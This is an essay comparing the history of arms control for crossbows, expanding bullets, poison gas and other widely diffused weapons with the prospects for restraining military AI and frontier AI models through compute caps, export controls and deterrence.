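# What made some cheap, widespread weapons controllable, and what that implies for AI

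## The weapons, the kinds of control, and the question about AI

Arms control is any restraint, agreed or tacit, on developing, making, holding, spreading or using a weapon. Many attempts at it concern widely diffused weapons, meaning those that many states or armed groups hold or could make cheaply. Restraint is harder to arrange for these than for a weapon that two or three governments own, because more parties have to agree and each can easily break the agreement. It has worked in some cases and failed in others. Armies have mostly kept poison gas off the battlefield since the First World War, but states abandoned the rules for submarine warfare as soon as those rules became inconvenient. Governments and researchers now want to know whether states could restrain artificial intelligence (AI), and studying the older weapons is one way to find out which conditions that would require.

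*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys more than forty attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu law to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. The first ten outcomes below follow its judgments. The last three rows concern export agreements, whose effect is harder to judge.

| Weapon | What happened |
|---|---|
| Crossbow | Popes forbade its use against Christians in 1097 and 1139, and European armies adopted it anyway. |
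| Early firearms in Japan | The Tokugawa government throttled gun-making from 1607, and guns stayed marginal for about 250 years. |
| Expanding bullets | States banned them from war in 1899 and armies have largely complied, though police forces use them. |
| Poison gas | A ban of 1899 failed in the First World War; later bans have mostly held, with violators such as Syria. |
| Biological weapons | States renounced their use in 1925 and their possession in 1972, and most have complied. |
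| Submarines | Rules to protect the crews of merchant ships collapsed in wartime. |
| Bombing of cities | A 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities failed. |
| Landmines | A 1997 treaty led most states to destroy their antipersonnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. |
| Cluster munitions | As of 2022 no party to the 2008 treaty had used them, while Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, all outside it, had. |
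| Blinding lasers | States banned them in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them, and the ban has held. |
| Small arms | Some forty countries coordinate their export controls, yet armed groups still obtain rifles and pistols easily. |
| Shoulder-fired missiles | Exporters tightened controls on these portable anti-aircraft weapons, which slowed their spread to armed groups without ending it. |
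| Drones | An export agreement of 1987 on missiles and uncrewed aircraft has not stopped their rapid spread. |

Some weapons on this list cost much more than a crossbow. A submarine, for example, had to be built in a shipyard. It is included because many navies could build or buy one, so no two governments could control it by an agreement between themselves.

### Four kinds of control

Scharre and Lamberth distinguish four kinds of arms control, which apply at different points in a weapon's life. Nonproliferation tries to prevent new holders from getting a weapon or the means to make it. A ban forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile a weapon but does not restrict the underlying technology, as with the landmine treaty. A limit on numbers caps how many of a weapon states may hold in peacetime, as the American and Soviet missile treaties did. A limit on use either prohibits using a weapon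 in war or sets conditions on its use. For example, a submarine captain had to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship.

States often add one kind of control to another. They renounced the use of chemical weapons in 1925, a group of exporting countries began restricting the ingredients in 1985, and a 1993 treaty banned possession.

Countries in a nonproliferation agreement mostly keep the weapons themselves and agree not to export them, which matters later for AI. The 1987 missile agreement works this way, as does the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which covers small arms among much else. Scharre and Lamberth call such groups security cartels. Members have their own reasons to comply, so cheating inside the group is a minor worry, but outsiders have no reason to cooperate, and the cartel can at most delay them. How long it can do so depends on how hard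 it is for outsiders to build the weapon alone or assemble it from commercial parts.

Whether a restraint is written into a treaty seems to matter little. Germany used gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying neutron bombs even though they had no agreement. A treaty is useful mainly because each side can learn from it what the other expects.

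Success is a matter of degree, since almost every arms control agreement is violated at some point. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when it changes what states do, so judging it requires guessing what they would otherwise have done. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many observers expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades. There are nine, which is a major success against that forecast, although the treaty has not achieved its goal of disarmament. The record on landmines is also mixed, with more than 53 million destroyed under the landmine treaty while Russia lays new ones in Ukraine. Some restraints hold for a period and then lapse. The limits on missile defence that Washington and Moscow accepted in 1972, for example, did not long outlast the Cold War.

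### Desirability and feasibility

To explain the mixed record, Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states wanted to restrain each weapon and whether they could. They drew these two questions from longer lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof.

Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Value is high where a weapon is effective, reaches targets that nothing else can reach, or decides battles. Horribleness covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and disruption of the political order, which is probably why medieval rulers hated a device that let a commoner kill a knight. Each state would like to keep the weapon while its enemies give it up. It will accept mutual restraint only if its enemies' giving up the weapon is worth losing its own, and only while it expects them to hold back too. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the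 most important factor. States have kept nuclear weapons and largely abandoned chemical ones, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons give their owners a military advantage that gas does not.

Feasibility has four parts:

- Clear rules. "No gas" leaves little to argue about, while a rule that permits a weapon in some circumstances invites each side to stretch them.
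- Ability to comply. A government may sincerely accept a limit that its forces cannot keep in combat, or that they break by accident.
- Ability to verify. States need some way of finding out whether others comply. Formal inspection is one way; satellites and other intelligence have sufficed for several treaties.
- Number of states needed. Two superpowers could settle much of Cold War arms control between them. A widely diffused weapon demands many more signatures.

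Most of the popular explanations for restraint fit this scheme. Low military value, stigma and fear of retaliation affect desirability. Simple rules, verifiability and dependence on a few suppliers affect feasibility, the last because it reduces the number of states whose consent matters. Apart from giving priority to military value, the scheme has no rule for weighing the factors when a weapon does well on one and badly on another. Blinding lasers do well on nearly all of them, so it is impossible to tell from their case alone which factor led to restraint.

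### Two different things called AI

"AI arms control" can refer to controlling military AI or frontier models, which have little in common as things to control. Military AI means the AI systems that armed forces use, including software that sorts intelligence or predicts when an engine will need repair. Most of the attention goes to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies train them, and people use them for anything from programming to medical questions.

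Controlling military AI means forbidding or limiting particular applications. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines it as diplomacy to limit those that seriously endanger public safety, deterrence or the global balance of power. The main test has been autonomous weapons, which states have discussed under the same convention that produced the blinding laser ban. In November 2026, a majority of states in Geneva backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the final text dropped it along with a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is unsettled. *Nations agree to extend talks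 on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the talks will run for two more years. The consensus rule requires every state to agree, so a single government can block the rest.

Controlling frontier models means deciding who may train, hold or run them. The most concrete version is a cap on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. In the regime that Barnett (2026) describes in *The Closing Window*, states would:

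- prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute;
- move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check there that nobody uses them for forbidden training;
- track chip production, so that new chips go only to those centres;
- restrict research that would make the cap easier to evade;
- open themselves to verification by rivals.

The regime targets training because training is hard to do on a small scale. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run the finished model, which is a set of files. The largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take up roughly a terabyte, and a state that had really deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to others that no copy survived. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even models trained under the cap would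 keep improving as data and algorithms improved.

Such a cap is in effect a ban on the largest training runs. Other proposals rely more on nonproliferation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to keep chips, research secrets and model weights from "rogue actors", much as the nuclear treaty keeps fissile material from terrorists. In practice, nonproliferation in AI has usually meant export controls on chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. The nearest multilateral precedent for controls on software is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members added "intrusion software" to their control list in 2013.

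A measure designed for frontier models can completely miss AI weapons, and vice versa. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie 2026) reports that Ukraine's army runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips about one-fourteenth as powerful as a high-end Nvidia H200. It concludes that limits on training compute cover only expensive systems and miss useful weapons. Conversely, even a perfect treaty on autonomous weapons would do nothing about a commercial model that could help someone design a pathogen. The two categories overlap where defence contractors build frontier models into command systems, which Fujimoto and Benz expect to happen more often.

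### Why compare AI with cheap weapons

The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. These works base the comparison on the scale of the possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the strategic importance of both technologies. Fujimoto and Benz also find the comparison useful because nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile great powers building agreements they could verify. That record ended in February 2026, when New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired.

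Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences, identified by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that count against the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but companies are developing AI. Nuclear weapons require large industrial facilities, while AI is digital. Nuclear arsenals evolved over decades, but AI may change substantially during a single negotiation. Another difference, according to the literature Hatz reviews, is that no event has produced agreement on the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

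Hatz defends the nuclear comparison without denying any of this, because it supplies a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and yields warnings. One warning comes from 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. A proposal that locked in one country's advantage in AI could be rejected for the same reason. These are good uses of the comparison, but they do not help with controlling a technology that many can acquire. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success of nuclear nonproliferation to the difficulty of building a bomb. We can therefore learn little from the nuclear record about restraint when that difficulty is gone.

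Crossbows, gas, landmines and drones are better evidence on that point, and they include many failures of control, which are needed to tell what made the successes different. They are a close comparison for military AI that runs on small, commercially available chips, but frontier models fit only partly. Training a frontier model requires scarce equipment, as a nuclear programme does, but copying one costs almost nothing. No weapon in the table spreads that easily, because each unit has to be manufactured.

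### The objection that AI is not a weapon

All these comparisons face the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a submarine. Scharre and Lamberth accept this description. They conclude that, because civilians everywhere want the technology, attempts to contain it will probably fail and an agreement would need a great many parties. A clear rule is also hard to find. "No AI" is less clear than "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI, and Scharre and Lamberth liken such a pledge to one of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century.

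Their answer is that states regulated particular weapons that industry produced and never tried to ban industry itself, so civilian chemistry and engines were unaffected. Some of those efforts failed because of how submarines and bombers turned out to work in war, not because the weapons were hard to define. By the same reasoning, states could restrict particular military uses of AI and leave the rest alone.

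The answer is convincing for military AI but weaker for frontier models, where states would have to restrict the general-purpose technology itself. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of their study, note that the ability to assist a cyberattack or a chemical attack is embedded in such a model by default, alongside its other abilities. Gupta and Reddie would classify systems by effect, so a system able to design new pathogens would count as weaponised whatever its developer intended. This gives regulators a criterion, but someone has to test each model against it. A compute cap would instead restrict models by size. Barnett's version would allow people to keep using existing models, which makes it much narrower than a pledge of "no AI".

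*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with the weapons that states have managed to control and finds that the biggest difference is how much states stood to lose by giving them up. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and often inferior to conventional arms. Nuclear weapons are very valuable, but only militarily. AI could bring both military and economic advantages, and a state that gave up the most advanced models would forgo both.

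## Low military value and the availability of substitutes

The most common explanation for restraint is that states give up weapons they can do without. Watts and Crootof, the legal scholars whose lists Scharre and Lamberth drew on, both rank a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important factor. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law, writes in a Hoover Institution essay that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

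A weapon's military value here means what a state would lose by giving it up, which can be small even for a very destructive weapon. If another weapon does nearly the same job, the state loses only the difference between the two. Crootof finds that weapons are hardest to ban when they are the only means of achieving something. The loss is also smaller once the enemy has learned to protect against the weapon. Some weapons also endanger the side that uses them. In the First World War, German troops carried a bayonet with a serrated back for sawing wood. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught carrying one. Germany lost almost nothing by doing so, because an ordinary bayonet was just as good in a fight.

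This explanation is easy to apply after the fact, because any weapon that armies have abandoned looks dispensable. To test it, we need evidence of a weapon's value other than whether states kept it.

### The crossbow bans

Pope Urban II condemned the use of crossbows against Christians at a synod in 1097, and Innocent II repeated the ban at the Second Lateran Council in 1139. A commoner could easily kill a knight with a crossbow. That probably made rulers hate the weapon, but it also made armies want it. By the end of the twelfth century crossbows were widely used, and in France they remained the standard archery weapon for several centuries. Even the popes ignored the ban. Stacey notes in *The Age of Chivalry* that the papacy hired hundreds of crossbowmen for its wars against the emperor Frederick II.

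The crossbow is less clear evidence that bans on useful weapons are futile than people often suggest. The church council that issued the ban in 1139 did not single out the crossbow. The translation in the Medieval Sourcebook forbids the art of slingers and archers, and *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of medieval Catholic thought on war, reads the text as covering both bows and crossbows. A commander who obeyed would therefore have lost the bow, the closest substitute, along with the crossbow, and would have had few other ways to kill at a distance. The translator, H. J. Schroeder, doubted that the rule concerned war at all. He thought it referred to shooting matches for wagers and so belonged with the same council's ban on tournaments. If he was right, the rule was not an attempt at arms control.

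A later English law shows more clearly how a weapon's value can defeat a restriction. In 1523 Henry VIII forbade anyone earning less than £100 a year to own a gun. Twenty years later, when England was at war with France, he allowed every male aged 16 or older to have one. Guns had changed little, but England now needed men who could shoot. Japan could let its guns fall out of use for so long partly because it had no foreign enemy.

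### Expanding bullets

The 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which left armies with a good substitute, lasted much better. An expanding bullet flattens when it hits a body and tears a wide wound. Soft lead bullets had always done this to some extent. A Swedish proposal to restrict them in 1874 failed because replacing them with harder bullets would have been too expensive.

*Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) explains that over the next 25 years armies adopted smokeless powder, which had large advantages over black powder but put so much force on a bullet that it needed a hard metal jacket. Jacketed bullets mostly kept their shape inside the body. Armies had therefore already bought the substitute for reasons unrelated to humanitarian concerns, and by 1899 a ban required no change from most of them.

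Britain was the exception. Its soldiers in India complained that the new jacketed bullet went straight through attackers without stopping them, so the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a version with the lead exposed at the tip. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017) attributes the difference in damage to how much of its energy each bullet gave up inside the body, which was about 20 per cent for the jacketed bullet and about 80 per cent for the "dum-dum".

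Delegates at The Hague adopted the ban by 22 votes to 2, with Portugal abstaining. Britain and the United States voted against it. Britain considered the bullets indispensable in colonial wars, but it accepted the ban in 1907, after it had dropped its plans to use them. Few other armies had used the bullets, so if arms control succeeds when it changes what states do, Britain is the main evidence that this ban achieved anything.

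Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, recounts how hunters and police forces took up the bullets outside war after 1899. Police are supposed to be more careful with human life than armies are, but they use the bullets partly because such bullets suit police work better than war. An officer firing at close range, with bystanders nearby, wants a bullet that stops an attacker at once and does not pass through the body. Police bullets also do less harm. According to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes*, a typical police pistol fires a bullet with about 490 joules of energy, against more than 3,000 for the dum-dum. With surgical care, about 12 per cent of people with a 500-joule wound to the abdomen die, compared with more than half of those with a 3,000-joule wound.

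Armies may want expanding bullets for pistols too. In 2015 the United States, which never joined the ban, began looking for a new military pistol that could fire them.

The older ban on exploding bullets is a better test of the explanation, because the weapon's value changed while the text stayed the same. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 prohibited explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Against a single soldier the explosive was redundant, since an ordinary bullet would already put the soldier out of action. When aircraft and lightly armoured vehicles appeared, small explosive projectiles became very useful against them. Armies adopted these projectiles, and later 40-millimetre grenades, with hardly any protest from other states. According to Trobec, lawyers then reinterpreted the rule to fit this practice, and most now read it as covering only bullets meant to explode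 in a human body, the use for which the explosive was redundant.

### Gas in the First World War

Poison gas is the best-known example of a weapon that states gave up because it did not work well, but in 1914 nobody knew how well it would work. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of 1899 prohibited only "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread harmful gas, and did not mention gas released from containers on the ground. It also applied only between its parties, and lapsed if a non-party joined the war.

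The first attempts to use gas failed. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October the Germans fired 3,000 irritant shells at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle, with no effect. In January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, but the cold turned the gas to liquid.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops and many of the Germans who released it. Many other French troops fled, leaving a gap in the line, but the German infantry hesitated to advance into the cloud and the army failed to exploit the gap. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered projectiles, not canisters. That was a correct reading of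 the text, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice. A few months later the British released chlorine in the same way at Loos, and the wind blew it back over their own trenches. Both sides soon turned to gas shells and openly disregarded the declaration.

By the end of the First World War, the armies had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth put gas deaths at about 90,000 of the war's 17 million, or roughly half of one per cent. The armies fired at least 700 gas shells for each of those deaths.

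Masks were a large part of the reason, since gas killed few soldiers who had protective gear. It injured far more people than it killed. Wounds from conventional weapons were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, so some military writers, such as Basil Liddell Hart, came to consider gas comparatively humane.

No army broke the deadlock with gas in more than three years of trying. That is a better measure of its military value than the death toll, because injured soldiers also leave the fighting and need care. The official British history of the war concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable … to no purpose".

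Generals used gas in 1915 despite its low military value because they could not yet know how low it was. They were desperate for a way out of the trenches, and Germany feared that France would find one first. American newspapers had wrongly reported that France possessed a poison gas shell, and Scharre and Lamberth think the reports may have encouraged Germany to develop gas of its own. Low value can restrain states only after they learn that a weapon has little value, and they learned this about gas by using it.

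### Gas and modern armies

The argument that gas has little use today rests on how modern armies fight. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, calls this way of fighting the "modern system". Modern weapons can destroy any fixed line of defence and any force that advances in the open, so troops survive by hiding and spreading out, and attack by moving quickly.

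Gas works badly against fast-moving troops because the harm depends on time as well as concentration. Toxicologists measure a dose by multiplying the chemical's concentration in the air by the minutes of exposure. For example, half of the people exposed to the nerve agent sarin die at 70 milligram-minutes per cubic metre, whether they breathe a high concentration briefly or a low one for longer. A unit that crosses a contaminated area in a tenth of the time receives a tenth of the dose, while soldiers in a trench have to stay in the gas. An attacking army that relies on speed would also have to mask its own troops before they entered ground it had gassed. Explosives have neither problem. In the Second World War, British planners thought that bombs would do more than gas against German troops landing on a beach.

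ACOUP points out that the states that have gone back to using gas do not have first-rate militaries. Both sides used it in the Iran–Iraq war, and the Syrian government used it mostly against civilians.

Scharre and Lamberth reply that gas would be valuable even if it killed nobody, because its threat forces the enemy to fight in masks. A soldier in a mask sees less, breathes with difficulty and shoots less accurately. They conclude that if military value were all that mattered, far more states would use gas. They think most states have held back because the suffering and the risk of retaliation outweigh the advantage.

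The reply shows that gas has some value, though perhaps less than the reply suggests. The side that uses gas also has to wear masks if it wants to follow up the attack, and both sides have to wear them once the enemy retaliates with gas. The remaining advantages are surprise and whatever gas can do that explosives cannot.

In some places, gas can do much that explosives cannot. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, disputes the view that chemical and biological agents have no place in modern conflict, citing their use against insurgents. Even a military as capable as America's used tear gas in Vietnam to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. People in an enclosed space cannot move away from the gas, and it does not disperse. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes* cites a calculation that one type of sprayer could fill a 200-cubic-metre tunnel with a potentially lethal dose in a minute.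 The American government maintained that this was the same gas that police used against riots.

Armies have therefore tended to use gas where it was most useful to them, against people who had no masks or could not get away. This supports the view that armies otherwise held back because gas had little military value. However, most of these people also had no gas to retaliate with, so the same cases fit equally well with the view that armies held back because they feared reprisal.

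### AI in the Iran war

Military AI appears much harder to do without than gas. Scharre and Lamberth expect it to speed up deployments and decisions and give commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that uses AI to process intelligence and help identify targets.

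Such a system is attractive largely because it is fast. Without Maven, the military could use a larger staff of human analysts. What it would lose depends on how many targets that staff could prepare in the same time, and on how much the additional strikes made possible by Maven would contribute to the war.

On the first day, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. Wan, Tefera and colleagues report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Citing a Military Times investigation, they think the likely cause was a targeting failure, not a malfunction. Maven had used old data that still listed the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for over a decade. They argue that the people involved deferred to the system because the operation was moving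 so fast.

The two causes in this account, old data and haste, call for different remedies. Human analysts using the same outdated list could have chosen the same target, and in that case the remedy is better data. If the operation moved too fast for anyone to check, a rule could require a check before each strike, though this would give up some of the speed that makes the system attractive. A military could adopt either remedy and still use AI to find targets.

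Commanders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its real value, as their beliefs about gas did in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth warn that militaries see AI as "game-changing" and may therefore refuse limits, even on systems that turn out to be less useful than expected. They think militaries' beliefs will become more realistic with experience, but by then the systems may be too deeply embedded to remove.

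### The value of frontier models

A state that gave up frontier models altogether would lose civilian benefits as well as military ones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* stresses this difference from older weapons.

A cap on training like Barnett's would sacrifice less, because existing models would stay in use and only the improvements in later models would be lost. The bullet ban similarly left armies with the jacketed bullets they already used. But most armies in 1899 had no plans for anything better, while AI developers were already working on their next models. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that the leading laboratories had invested heavily in large-scale compute, though it was not yet clear whether the results were worth the cost. The spending suggests that the laboratories did not consider their existing models a good enough substitute for the next ones.

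### Uses of AI that states might give up

The history of bullets suggests looking for narrow uses of AI that add little to what a military can already do.

Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is a good candidate for arms control. The main thing AI could add is speed, and a state whose missile submarines would survive a first strike does not need to respond within minutes. Such a state therefore loses little by leaving the decision with a human, while a mistaken launch could destroy it. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The argument is weaker for a state with a few vulnerable missiles, which might lose them all while its leaders deliberated. It also does not cover AI that analyses radar and satellite data for signs of an attack, because doing this faster and better would give leaders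 more time to think.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case because the obvious substitute, the same weapon with a human operator who approves each attack by radio, depends on a link that an enemy can jam. A weapon that needs no operator is most valuable when that link is jammed. States might more easily give up autonomy where communications are reliable, or where targets are slow enough for a person to decide whether to attack.

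For frontier models, much depends on whether developers can remove a dangerous ability and keep the rest. Most governments have renounced biological weapons, and few would admit to needing a model that helps design pathogens, so they should lose little by giving up that ability. But removing it may be difficult if, as Lamberth and Scharre believe, it comes by default with the model's other abilities. Hacking skill would be especially hard to separate, because repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

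## Restraint that depends on the other side's restraint

Fear of retaliation explains the record on gas about as well as low military value does. Scharre and Lamberth think this fear, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

Reciprocity is restraint that each side keeps up only while the other does. It requires neither inspectors nor trust. Each side keeps the weapon ready but holds back because it expects the other to retaliate with its own. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that this takes a promise as well as a threat. As *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) summarises the argument, an adversary must believe that it will suffer if it attacks and be left alone if it does not. An army that expects to be attacked with gas even if it holds back has no reason not to use gas first.

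The threat of retaliation works only if the victim notices the attack, knows who carried it out, and can retaliate in a way that hurts the attacker.

### Gas in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but not its possession. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations that the ban would apply only towards other parties and would lapse towards any state that broke it. Among these states the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed but did not ratify until the 1970s, so no treaty barred them from using gas against each other in the Second World War, yet they used hardly any in almost four years of fighting.

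All the main powers had gas stockpiles. Germany also had about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent unknown to the Allies, who had no treatment ready for it. But Hitler's advisers believed the Allies had probably discovered nerve agents too, and could produce more of the older gases than Germany could. The first belief was wrong, but it probably helped restrain Germany. Germany also had much to lose from a gas war, because its army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas, and by 1943 Allied bombers could do far more damage to German cities than German bombers could do to British ones.

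In May 1942 Winston Churchill threatened to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. In June 1943 Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first.

To be able to carry out the threat, the Allies had to keep gas near the front, which was dangerous. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs. The gas injured hundreds of people and killed dozens. The Allies kept the cause secret, partly because they feared Germany would take the cargo as a sign that the Allies were about to use gas.

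In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked the military chiefs to consider gassing Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would reply in kind. This is good evidence that fear of retaliation helped prevent the use of gas, since Churchill wanted to use it.

The American decision not to use gas on Japan in 1945 is harder to explain by fear of retaliation. By then Japan had almost no means of retaliating against American territory, and American planners were considering gas for the coming invasion. Japan could still have gassed the invading troops or Chinese civilians, but its weakness suggests that something besides fear held the Americans back, such as Roosevelt's well-known dislike of the weapon.

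### Victims who could not answer

Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937 but refrained from using it against the Americans. The same army had the same weapon in both places, but the Chinese could not retaliate with gas. They also had few masks, which made gas more useful against them, so fear of retaliation may explain only part of the difference. In 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate on China's behalf. Japanese forces still used gas there afterwards, perhaps because they doubted that the United States would start a gas war for an ally.

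Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol when Italy invaded in October 1935. From December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on soldiers and villagers, many of them barefoot. Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any aircraft. Italy defended the gas attacks as a reprisal for atrocities against Italian prisoners. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in June 1936, and a week later its members voted to lift the economic sanctions imposed on Italy for the invasion.

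Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and added tabun in 1984. United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks in March 1984, but the Security Council did not blame Iraq by name until 1986. Iran knew who was responsible, but it lacked a comparable arsenal and used far less gas in return, if any. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed several thousand civilians.

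Three years later Iraq fought a coalition led by the United States and left its remaining chemical weapons unused. President George H. W. Bush had warned Iraq of the strongest possible response if it used them. The coalition did not plan to answer with gas and did not need to, because it could do enough harm by other means. Its troops also had protective suits and moved quickly, so Iraq had less to gain from gas than it had against Iran.

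In Syria, the only credible threat of retaliation came from outsiders. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's estimate. When the United States threatened air strikes, the Syrian government agreed to surrender its chemical weapons. It kept or rebuilt some capacity, and another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the attack had come from. The Syrian government denied responsibility for both attacks, and Russia backed its denials. A government fighting to survive could tolerate an occasional strike on an airfield.

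### Possession, and groups that expect punishment anyway

Fear of retaliation discourages states from using a weapon but gives them a reason to keep it, since a state without the weapon cannot threaten to retaliate in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of poison gas during the Cold War. They agreed to destroy their stocks only under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspection.

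The threat of retaliation also does little to deter a group with no territory or army to strike. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that predicted the end of the world, recruited chemists and built its own sarin plant. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police first suspected a local resident who had reported the attack, so the group went unpunished for months. On 20 March 1995 members punctured bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

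Aum did have something to lose. It owned property, and its leaders could be executed, as they later were. But they had learned that police were about to raid the group, and they hoped the subway attack would disrupt the raid. They expected punishment whether they attacked or not, so the threat of it no longer deterred them.

### Retaliation when the danger lies in building

Reciprocity could restrain some uses of AI. A state that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack can reply with one of its own, if it can work out who attacked. A mutual promise to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce this way, because neither side could easily know when the other had broken it. The victim of a drone strike can see the damage but often cannot tell whether a human approved the target, since the same drone may fly with or without an operator.

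Much of the harm feared from frontier models comes from building them at all. A developer might lose control of its system, or the system might give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else. A rival could retaliate in kind only by building such a system too. That second, hurried project would add to everyone's risk from a loss of control, including the rival's own, and it might come too late to counter a decisive lead.

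The prospect of an arms race can still deter states when racing only costs them money. Scharre and Lamberth note that the powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 mainly wanted to avoid an expensive competition in warships. Battleships earned no revenue, but companies can sell access to the AI models they train, which helps pay for an AI race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference from nuclear deterrence in a simple model. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. It gains a prize V if it succeeds, suffers damage D if it fails, and pays a cost I either way. Waiting is worth about zero, because the peace holds. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

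V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 10. The prize must then exceed 120 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 1,000 if the chance is one in ten. Deterrence is therefore strong when weapons are very destructive and arsenals are hard to eliminate.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the model, the winner of a race to AGI dominates the loser in every field, so the loser cannot strike back. If the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers the disaster too. Waiting is therefore no longer safe, and each side has a reason to go first.

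The result depends heavily on assuming total dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes an AI advantage that would leave the enemy's nuclear deterrent intact from one that would cancel it, for example by revealing where its missile submarines are. If the deterrent remained intact, the loser of the race could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a threat of sabotage rather than of racing. Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could secretly degrade a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. Rivals would have a motive whether they feared that the project would escape control or that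 it would work as intended. The paper argues that such sabotage is relatively easy, and that the leading AI powers are therefore already in this position.

Deterrence by sabotage avoids the main defect of retaliation by racing, because the offender loses its project and nobody else has to build a dangerous system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that mutual deterrence of this kind would slow both sides down.

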